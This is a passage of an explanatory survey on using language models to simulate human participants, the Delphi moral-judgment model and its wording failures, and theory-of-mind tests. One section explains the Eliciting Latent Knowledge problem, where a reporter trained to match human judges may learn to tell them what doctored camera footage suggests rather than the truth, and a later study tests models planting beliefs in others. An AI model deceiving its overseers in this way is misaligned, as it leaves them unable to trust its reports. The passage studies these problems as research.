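| Phi-4 14B | No | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | No | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 62.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 60.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 55.7% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.1% | 60.0% |

The three advanced reasoning models agreed with people less than Phi-4, a much smaller model. But Gemma 3, which is also small, agreed with people about as little as the reasoning models did, so reasoning ability is not the only influence on agreement. The majority human answers are a weak standard for comparison because there were only about four human answers per question.

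Advanced reasoning models mostly differed from people by being stricter. People accepted about half of the shares that met only the weaker standards, while these models accepted almost none. When participants could see the whole division of the treasure instead of only their own share, people's acceptance rate changed little (80% to 86%), while GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 33% to 19%. Seeing a better share may have made an otherwise adequate one look inadequate.

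In one version of the task, participants also knew how much the other pirates valued the shares. All the models took more than 80% of the chances to make a swap that benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. Many of the human participants made swaps that helped the other pirate at their own expense, which most models never did. The models' choices are easier to justify economically, but a model used in a negotiation might turn down deals that its client would have accepted.

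The researchers then fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma 3 on the human answers. Phi-4 matched people more often on whether a share was acceptable, but it did so by giving the most common answer instead of distinguishing better between fair and unfair shares. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers blame the small dataset and do not rule out that fine-tuning could work with more data.

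### Models as stand-ins for participants

Simulated participants are cheap and fast, and they can answer hundreds of questions without getting bored. Dillion and colleagues still thought that models would probably never fully replace people. They proposed using them for topics where obvious features drive people's judgments, such as whether someone caused harm on purpose. In their data, GPT-3.5 diverged from people where intuitions compete. Unlike people, it did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. GPT-3.5's low score on MoCa's dilemmas also supports limiting models to topics with obvious features.

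They also expected models to be most accurate for English speakers in Western countries, whose writing dominates the training data. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study that supports this, in which models underestimated the moral concerns of people in non-Western countries and overestimated those of Westerners.

Perhaps their most important condition is that a model counts as "only a single participant". Asking it repeatedly gives much the same opinion each time, as the surveys of simulated populations also found. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the campaign for wrongfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 2.19 among people. A researcher who treated these ratings as coming from ten people would estimate the average at 3.86, give or take 0.07, when the human average was 2.60.

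Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use models as participants at all. They cite an argument by Harding and colleagues that researchers can't be sure a simulation is accurate without checking it against human data, and that once they have that data, they no longer need the simulation. The argument is too strong if the human data cover only some of the questions. A researcher could ask people 50 questions from a large pool, measure the model's error on them, and use the model for the rest, with that margin of error. But this works only for questions of the same kind. A researcher who had checked the models only on the original moral scenarios would not have known how badly they did on the reworded ones.

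*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that participants simulated by language models can help to show whether an effect exists, but not how large it is among people. Researchers need an estimate of that size even to plan a study, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size. If researchers had used GPT-4's gender effect of 0.4 to plan a Moral Machine study, and the human effect was 0.1, they would have recruited about a sixteenth of the people they needed.

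*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that high correlations between model and human responses, and similar checks, cannot rule out systematic bias, so they do not justify substituting models for people in research meant to confirm a hypothesis. A close match also does not explain anything about the human mind, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists treating alignment as explanation as one of the fallacies.

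Both sides accept that models can help researchers test questions before asking people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) does this with 50 simulated participants, each with a biography that the model writes without seeing the study. It treats their answers as evidence about the draft questions, not about people. For example, if several simulated participants take "acceptable" to mean "legal", the researcher can reword the question before recruiting anyone.

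## Delphi: training a model on crowd judgments of right and wrong

GPT-3.5 picked up its moral judgments from general text, but Delphi, the model it outscored in Dillion and colleagues' comparison, learned from labelled examples. Delphi's developers trained it to predict what crowd workers would say about an act, then tested its predictions. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, 2022), the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle, put Delphi online on 14 October 2021. Visitors could type in any act and get a short verdict, such as "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

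The site received more than four million queries, and its worst verdicts soon spread on social media. Researchers began to argue about whether predicting moral opinions amounts to telling people what to do.

### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million examples from five existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

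| Source | Examples | What crowd workers did |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Wrote rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Wrote short stories with a moral and an immoral act |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Chose the less ethical of two acts |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Marked whether online posts were offensive |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Labelled clear-cut everyday acts |

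Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples. Many of its situations came from two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The rest came from an advice column and a collection of short stories. Paid crowd workers, not Reddit users, judged these situations by writing rules of thumb that each pair an action ("running the blender at 5am") with a judgment ("it's rude").

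The 1.7 million judgments include several versions of the same rules, so people did not make each one separately. Jiang and colleagues got about five examples from each of the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry by rephrasing acts as questions, adding background and reversing judgments. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with the second.

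ETHICS excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing by design, whereas MoCa's moral stories are all dilemmas. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objects that Delphi's developers called their data diverse without evidence that the crowd workers were. The later journal version of the Delphi study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the judgments as coming mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

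### How Delphi learned and how well it scored

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by fine-tuning a model called UNICORN on the Norm Bank. Some of them had earlier made UNICORN by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on commonsense benchmarks including Social IQa and WinoGrande. The benchmark training made almost no difference, since a Delphi built directly on T5 scored within 0.3 points of the final model on every automatic test.

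Training of this kind usually adjusts a model to minimize

−Σ log *p*(*j* | *s*)

where *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to a worker's judgment *j* of a situation *s*, and the sum runs over all the examples. Suppose 60% of workers call an act rude and 40% call it okay. The sum is then smallest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.6, so a perfectly trained model would reproduce the workers' split. The demonstration showed a single verdict, though, which hides the 40% who disagreed.

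Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". They ran several tests, and the results depend on what counts as correct.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Matches the label: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Matches the label: agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
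| New workers find the verdict on an act plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | |
| New workers find the verdict on a statement plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | |

The 92.8% figure, the average of the last two rows, is the share of Delphi's written verdicts that at least two of three new workers found plausible. This is a more lenient test than checking whether workers would independently give the same verdict. GPT-3 chose the correct label out of three only half the time, yet the workers accepted 84% of its written verdicts on acts.

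Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi's 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples, but the 60.2% is an average of matches with labels. On the same plausibility test as Delphi, GPT-3 with 30 examples averaged 82.8%. In the journal version, they report 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples and conclude that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. Their own experiments weaken this conclusion. A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with all of it. So few examples could hardly teach a model morality from scratch, so they probably taught it mostly to express what it had already learned from general text in the form the test required.

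### Verdicts that turned on a phrase

A good model of moral judgment should respond to some small changes of wording. Delphi rated "killing a bear" as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Delphi was right on 88.7% of the 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test such changes, compared with 75.4% for the better of two GPT-3 set-ups.

Delphi also responded to changes that should make no difference. The examples below come from Jiang and colleagues, except the driving example, which comes from a press report in the AI Incident Database.

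| Act | Verdict | Reworded act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |
| Drunk driving | Wrong | Having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one | Okay |

According to the same press report, adding "if it makes everyone happy" led Delphi to approve of almost any act. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to such phrases usually accompanying good acts, so that the model treated them as a sign of one. This shortcut made Delphi's judgments too sensitive to wording. Schröder and colleagues found the opposite fault in GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings barely moved when changing a word reversed a scenario's meaning.

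Hardly any crowd worker would approve of genocide because it creates jobs, so Delphi's approval is a bad prediction of what people say. Better training could correct it. But when Delphi correctly predicts a prejudice that most workers share, more accurate prediction cannot solve the problem.

### What the developers altered

The developers added a disclaimer to the website within days and soon required visitors to tick three boxes accepting its terms before asking a question, according to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. They also withdrew a feature that compared two acts or people. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported verdicts that being straight was "more morally acceptable" than being gay, and that being a white man was "more morally acceptable" than being a Black woman.

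The researchers then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about gender, race or other social identities. At least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to form statements like "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every disagreement by the model as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements and Delphi+ with 0.7%. For groups defined by wealth or class, the rate was 6.1% for Delphi and 2.0% for Delphi+.

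When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the original Delphi's disagreement fell to 0.2%. They suggest that the first wording led the model to describe the world as it is, where poor people often cannot exercise their rights. If so, some of the answers counted as errors might have been accurate descriptions.

The developers also changed how they described their goal. In their first paper, they set out to assess whether language models could "make moral decisions". In the revised version, they replaced this with "predict moral judgments".

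### Why an average of opinions is not a moral standard

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that the task itself is the problem and that higher accuracy would not fix it. Calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it, so they argue that a system that produces such verdicts prescribes behavior, whatever its developers intend. They also object to treating the average opinion as the right one.

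Talat and colleagues draw a comparison with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check the guesses by weighing the ox, but moral questions have no such check, and a majority can hold plainly unjust views. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe, and point out that many people once accepted slavery.

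Even if moral questions do have correct answers, averaging people's judgments does not remove the errors they share. In the ox example, suppose each person's guess is the true weight plus an error *b* that everyone shares and an error *e* of their own. Averaging the guesses of *n* people shrinks the typical effect of the individual errors by a factor of √*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. If individual errors are typically 50 kilograms, averaging 100 guesses reduces their effect to about 5 kilograms. But if a thick coat makes everyone guess 30 kilograms too high, the average will still be about 30 kilograms too high. Similarly, recruiting more annotators from the same population does not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

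Talat and colleagues worry that automated verdicts would reduce the kind of argument through which societies have often corrected shared moral errors. Nobody can ask Delphi to defend a verdict, and no crowd worker is responsible for one. Talat and colleagues also doubt that all of Delphi's verdicts are moral judgments. When asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, Delphi answered "It's bad", which is reasonable medical advice but doesn't mean the drinker is a bad person.

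### The reply that Delphi only describes

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi reports common moral beliefs without endorsing them. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981. Social scientists who report that most people in a country disapprove of divorce need not disapprove of it themselves. The developers add that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority, and that drawing conclusions about what people ought to do from common opinion would take further arguments, which they do not offer.

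Their own definitions make this reply hard to accept for the system they released. They classify "people think abandoning babies is bad" as descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive. Delphi's verdicts, such as "It's bad" and "You shouldn't", have the prescriptive form. Delphi's output also didn't state who answered or how many of them agreed, as a survey report would by saying, for instance, that 70% of a sample of American crowd workers called an act rude.

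An answer can be a prediction without being worded as one, as when a forecaster says "rain tomorrow". Visitors who understood "It's rude" to mean "American crowd workers would probably call this rude" could read Delphi as a survey. But AI2 (2021) encouraged a different reading by introducing it in a newsletter as "a first step toward machine morality".

The uses Jiang and colleagues propose for Delphi are harder to reconcile with pure description. In one experiment, they had a language model write several continuations of a story and used Delphi to pick the most morally positive one. Delphi's prediction of what people approve of works as a norm here, because it determines what another system does. The researchers also say their aims are "primarily descriptive", with allowances for countering social bias. A purely descriptive project would have no reason to treat an accurately predicted prejudice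 as an error.

Delphi's developers have a better answer to another of Talat and colleagues' points, that a moral standard cannot rest on conflicting judgments. Moral philosophers often start from conflicting intuitions and revise both the intuitions and their general principles until the two fit together. John Rawls, whose work inspired Delphi's design, called the result reflective equilibrium. Conflicting judgments can therefore be a reasonable starting point, but the developers acknowledge that Delphi's training includes no step that reconciles them.

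### What people say, what they would endorse and what is right

The dispute involves three possible targets for a model. Smoking in enclosed public places was once normal in much of the world, and a model trained then to predict what people say would have called it okay. A model of what people would endorse on reflection might have called it wrong, because many smokers would have changed their minds after learning that smoke harms others. The third target is what is actually right. If harming bystanders for pleasure is wrong, smoking near them was wrong even if no amount of reflection would have persuaded the smokers.

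Crowd labels directly measure only the first. Rawls's 1951 proposal, which Jiang and colleagues cite as the forerunner of their method, was closer to the second. He wanted the considered judgments of competent people, made calmly and with knowledge of the facts. A worker paid to judge many one-line situations may have no chance to ask about the facts or reconsider.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, draws finer distinctions among the things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit asks an assistant to order cigarettes. Their instructions and past behaviour favour placing the order, but their informed preferences and interests probably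 count against it. An assistant following moral values would also consider the people who will breathe the smoke.

Delphi's target is closest to the last of these, though it measures a society's values by the quick opinions of some of its members. Gabriel doubts that developers can settle which moral theory is true. He argues that they should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Crowd labels could help by showing where people disagree, but a majority verdict is not evidence that the minority could accept it.

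### Rewarding a model for matching its judges

Crowd workers can also be wrong about facts. Suppose most of them think that mixing two cleaning products is harmless, but a model has learned from chemistry texts that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Training the model to match the workers would teach it to answer "It's okay" anyway.

Alignment researchers study a general version of this problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, and the researchers want to extract it.

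An obvious method is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening, and to reward it when its answers match those of human judges. At least two kinds of reporter could do well. One translates the information in the prediction model into honest answers. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the camera footage.

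If the judges answer 1,000 training questions and get 50 wrong, an honest reporter with perfect information matches them on 950, but a perfect human simulator matches them on all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Correcting those 50 labels would make training favour the honest reporter, but researchers can correct only the errors they notice. If they instead train only on questions that the judges get right, both reporters match every label, so training favours neither. But an honest answer matters most when the cameras have fooled the judges, and the two reporters would still differ on a later question of that kind.

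This argument shows that the reward cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that real models become human simulators. Predicting a person's beliefs might take more computation than reporting the facts, in which case a model could learn the honest method first. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, discusses trying to detect a simulator by comparing the reporter with a model known to predict human behaviour. That comparison could be hard to interpret, because an honest reporter must also understand people well enough to answer their questions. Researchers are still working on the problem, and Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) have defined it mathematically using diagrams of cause and influence.

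If Delphi is meant only to describe people's judgments, it should simulate the judges. Simulating them is a failure only when someone relies on Delphi's verdicts to find out what is true or right. High agreement with the judges cannot show whether Delphi identifies what is true or right or only simulates them, unless researchers can establish the answers to some test questions independently of those judges.

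### Human ratings combined with written principles

The journal version of the Delphi study adds rules to the crowd's judgments. Its hybrid system collects Delphi's verdicts on an act, its paraphrases and its parts, along with verdicts from ten written principles such as "do not kill". It then looks for a large set of verdicts that do not contradict one another and takes a majority vote among them. Delphi alone rated "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, while the hybrid rated it negative. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on difficult queries from the website and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. Crowd workers labelled both sets, so accuracy still measures agreement with people.

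Developers of current assistants also use both. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked about a thousand people to rank model responses, compared their rankings with its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and changed parts of the document as a result. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said the models use it to write training examples and rank possible responses. Written principles have identifiable authors, and the public can read and dispute the principles, which partly answers Talat and colleagues' concern about responsibility. But a model that ranks responses according to a constitution is also a judge, and another model trained on its rankings can learn to predict its mistakes.

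## False-belief tests: what passing a psychologist's task shows

A system that predicts what judges will conclude from doctored camera footage has to keep track of a belief that differs from the facts. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Adults use it constantly, as when they understand "It's a bit hot in here" as a request to open a window.

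### The Sally-Anne task

The best-known test for young children is a story that a researcher acts out with dolls:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back and wants her marble.

The child then says where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. Researchers also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child followed the story. Children start to pass at around age four, while younger children tend to say Sally will look in the box.

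The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If Anne had left the marble in the basket, a child could answer "the basket" just because the marble was there. Once Anne has moved it to the box, a child who answers from their own knowledge says "the box", while one who considers what Sally saw says "the basket". Psychologists therefore take consistently correct answers as evidence that a child can set aside what they know and reason from what someone else believes.

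In a related test, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets and is asked to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

### Kosinski's dilemma

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski gave 40 stories of these two kinds to successive versions of GPT-3. He reported that a January 2022 version solved 70% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, and that GPT-3.5 solved about 90%.

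In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 99% of the time. Given a sentence about what she would see on opening the bag, it wrote "popcorn", so it had not simply confused the label with the contents.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) paraphrases a dilemma that these results seemed to pose. Either the standard tests are valid and language models therefore have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must therefore re-examine and perhaps abandon the tests. According to Ullman, Kosinski took the first view.

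### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned how such stories usually end rather than following what the characters could see and know. So he changed a detail in each story so that the usual ending no longer fitted, much as Schröder and colleagues later did with moral scenarios. Four of his eight alterations use the story about the bag of popcorn. The other four use a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

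| Alteration | GPT-3.5's answer about the character's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it's popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | The first container | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | The basket | 97% |
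| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The basket | 99% |

GPT-3.5 gave the usual ending every time. Its answers also depended on small changes to the prompt. When the story about the transparent bag ended with Sam delighted because "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", but an accidental double space earlier in the text switched the answer to "chocolate".

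A few of the stories are less clear-cut than they look. If Sam can't read or see inside the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn either. In another story, John could walk into the room without noticing the cat. Ullman checked this second possibility by adding that John looks carefully around the room, and the errors with transparent containers persisted.

Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 problems like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorized answers rather than learning to multiply.

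### Kosinski's revised tasks

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures cannot establish how often a model succeeds. By then he had also made his own test much stricter. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, added three control stories to each task in which the character's belief is true, two of them similar to alterations Ullman had tried. This is how GPT-4 completed a sentence about what Sam tells a friend she has found:

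| Version | What Sam should believe | GPT-4's correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| Sam only reads the label | Chocolate | 100% |
| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label correctly says "popcorn" | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin Sam believes tells her it's popcorn | Popcorn | 99.6% |

A program that always repeated the label would pass the first and third versions but fail the others. Kosinski also repeated all four versions with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and asked about both the contents and the belief each time. He counted the task as solved only if a model got all 16 answers right.

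GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected faults in the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. The January 2022 model that had seemed to match six-year-olds solved only 5%. Most of the success that first prompted the dilemma therefore came from a test that models could too easily pass without tracking beliefs.

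One wrong answer fails a whole task, so these percentages can exaggerate the difference between models. If errors were independent, GPT-4 would pass 75% of tasks by getting about 98.2% of individual answers right (0.982¹⁶ ≈ 0.75), and GPT-3.5 would pass 20% by getting about 90.4% right.

The strict scoring also complicates the comparison with children. Kosinski again found that GPT-4 performed as well as six-year-olds, using an analysis of 178 earlier studies, but most studies of children don't require 16 correct answers in a row. Six-year-olds would probably score lower on his version.

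### People take the altered stories

Ullman had assumed that anyone with theory of mind would get his altered stories right. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, as part of a larger comparison of 1,907 people with the models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

People and models both scored almost perfectly on ordinary Sally-Anne stories. They did as well on new stories the researchers wrote, so the models had not merely memorized published items. But because nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale, the test could not show any difference between people and models.

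Another 757 people then took tests based on altered stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. The changes were evidently not trivial for people, although Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that the models still did significantly worse than people did.

### The robot with a red dot

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. It can mean giving the same answers as people (a behaviour match) or using the same process to reach them (a computation match). Most positive findings are evidence of a behaviour match. For example, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that GPT-4 outscored adults on statements with six levels of belief, of the kind "Ann thinks that Ben believes that Cara knows...". Most negative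 findings come from altered items designed to test for a computation match. Both sets of findings can be true, because a model can give the usual answers to familiar stories without using the process that people use.

Their example of a robot shows that Kosinski's dilemma leaves out a possibility. In the mirror test, a researcher puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places them in front of a mirror. If the child or animal touches its own forehead and not the reflection, the researcher concludes that it recognizes itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. When the robot passes, the engineer concludes that either the robot recognizes itself or the mirror test is worthless for people. But the test could be valid for people even though the robot passes without recognizing itself.

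Neither conclusion follows, because the robot passed by using a rule written for the test, and there is no reason to think children use that rule. Similarly, a language model could pass the Sally-Anne task without theory of mind, and the task could still be a good test for children.

The example shows only that this is possible. The engineer knows the robot's rule because they wrote it, but nobody wrote a rule for the Sally-Anne task into GPT-4. To learn how a model answers, researchers have to run further tests or examine its internal processes.

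### Why a valid test for children may not be valid for a model

A test result is evidence of an ability only if test-takers without the ability would usually fail. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that a test-taker has the ability by

P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that test-takers with theory of mind pass 95% of the time. Children without it pass 10% of the time, because they usually name the place where the marble really is. A child with the ability is therefore 9.5 times as likely to pass as one without it, so a pass raises a 50% chance that a child has the ability to about 90%. But a model without the ability might pass 90% of the time because it had learned how these stories end. A model with the ability would then be only about 1.06 times as likely to pass, and a pass would raise a 50% chance to about 51%.

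Psychologists can assume that the second number is low for children because of what they know about children. Ullman notes that children receive orders of magnitude less input than a language model and that there is reason to think their minds have a different structure. Four-year-olds also have not read articles about the Sally-Anne task, whereas *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included earlier collections of theory-of-mind tests.

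The task may also be easier for a model than for a person. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the hard part for people is holding back their own view of where the object is. A model that has no body or viewpoint of its own may not face this difficulty.

Researchers can also check whether people answer by picking up on patterns in the words. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how Trott and colleagues used a language model's word probabilities as a baseline for people's answers to a false-belief story. If these probabilities fully accounted for the answers, the task would be weaker evidence that people, too, have an ability separate from picking up on such patterns. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 struggled to match or account for people's answers.

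Kosinski accepts that models have seen similar stories but doesn't think this undermines his argument. Children also seem to develop theory of mind partly by hearing about people with different beliefs, and a memorized ending would not fit his control stories. He adds, following Alan Turing, that people credit one another with thoughts on the basis of behaviour, so it matters little in practice whether a model has theory of mind or only behaves as if it did. This is reasonable as long as the behaviour continues in unfamiliar situations. A model used to notice customers' misunderstandings, for example, also needs to notice those that don't resemble a textbook story.

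### When a wrong answer has another cause

Altered stories are harder to pass with a memorized ending, but they also add other demands. Hu and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Hu and Frank, warn that a model may fail because it has to keep track of more characters, handle unfamiliar words or reason about physical objects. Developmental psychologists have also found that when they reduce the other demands of a task, some younger children who would have failed it show signs of understanding beliefs.

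The earlier calculation shows how much such demands matter. Suppose a model without theory of mind passes an altered story 10% of the time. If test-takers with the ability pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has it from 50% to about 5%. If the story is so demanding that test-takers with the ability pass only half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 36%.

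In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out why models failed. They concluded that models often didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize its contents. Kosinski had similarly suggested that GPT-3.5 might not understand transparency.

Whether this excuses the failure depends on what theory of mind includes. Not knowing that light passes through clear plastic is a gap in physical knowledge, but knowing that people learn by seeing is part of theory of mind in the classification Sarıtaş and colleagues use. A model that could describe transparent plastic correctly but not work out what Sam would know from looking at it would therefore lack part of theory of mind.

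A story's wording can also mislead. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent-bag story that adds that Sam cannot smell or taste the contents. This would be too obvious to mention in real life, so a reader may assume that the writer had a reason for including it and conclude that Sam must rely on the label.

Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes answered wrongly because it didn't commit to an inference it could evidently make. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill and calls the curtains horrible, although Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information, which counted as wrong. But when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

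Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the original question, where the right answer is always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers then wrote some stories that implied the speaker did know and others that gave no hint. Llama 2's answers did not differ reliably between the two, so it probably scored well largely because it tended to assume ignorance.

### Newer models on altered stories

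*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested reasoning models on stories with Ullman's alterations. The models were completely wrong on only two of the alterations, transparent containers and objects placed *on* containers instead of in them. In both, the character could tell where the object was by looking.

A summary of Claude's reasoning about one of these stories began by calling it "a classic false belief task". Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, had proposed that wrongly inferring a false belief when a container is transparent would indicate explicit training on such tests. The study of reasoning models offers a different explanation. It suggests that a solver has to picture the scene to see why the alteration matters. Its results fit this explanation better, because a model repeating a single memorized ending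 should also have failed when Mark phoned John or when the question was about Mark. But Ullman published his stories in 2023, so newer models may have trained on them.

If a developer trains a model on the items it failed, its score can rise even though it still answers in the same way. Hu and colleagues call this problem "training away" and recommend testing open models that don't change after release. Pang and colleagues want tests with radically different patterns, because changing only the names and objects leaves the familiar structure in place.

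A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found signs that published research can influence a model's answers directly. In its story, Alice leaves her violin in a blue container, one of four, and her sister moves it to a red one. GPT-5 had to predict how people would answer. Its figure for the blue container was 80–85%, compared with a human figure of 59–71%. GPT-5 mentioned research findings in 46–62% of its written reasoning, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container, but those findings typically come from stories with two containers. It mentioned the explanation the researchers consider correct, that people's own knowledge of where the violin is affects their predictions, in only 15–21%.

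### Acting on another's beliefs

Most people use theory of mind to decide what to do, not to answer questions about a story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give others particular beliefs. On its false-belief tasks, the published differences imply average scores of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.1. The gap between people and Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. Two older, smaller Claude models scored at or near zero. Because people scored only about 55%, these tasks are more informative than the Sally-Anne task, on which both adults and models get almost everything right.

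Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games in which a player gains by anticipating an opponent. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the employee's choices over 150 rounds. The table shows the models' average points per round, first with an ordinary prompt and then when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

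| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

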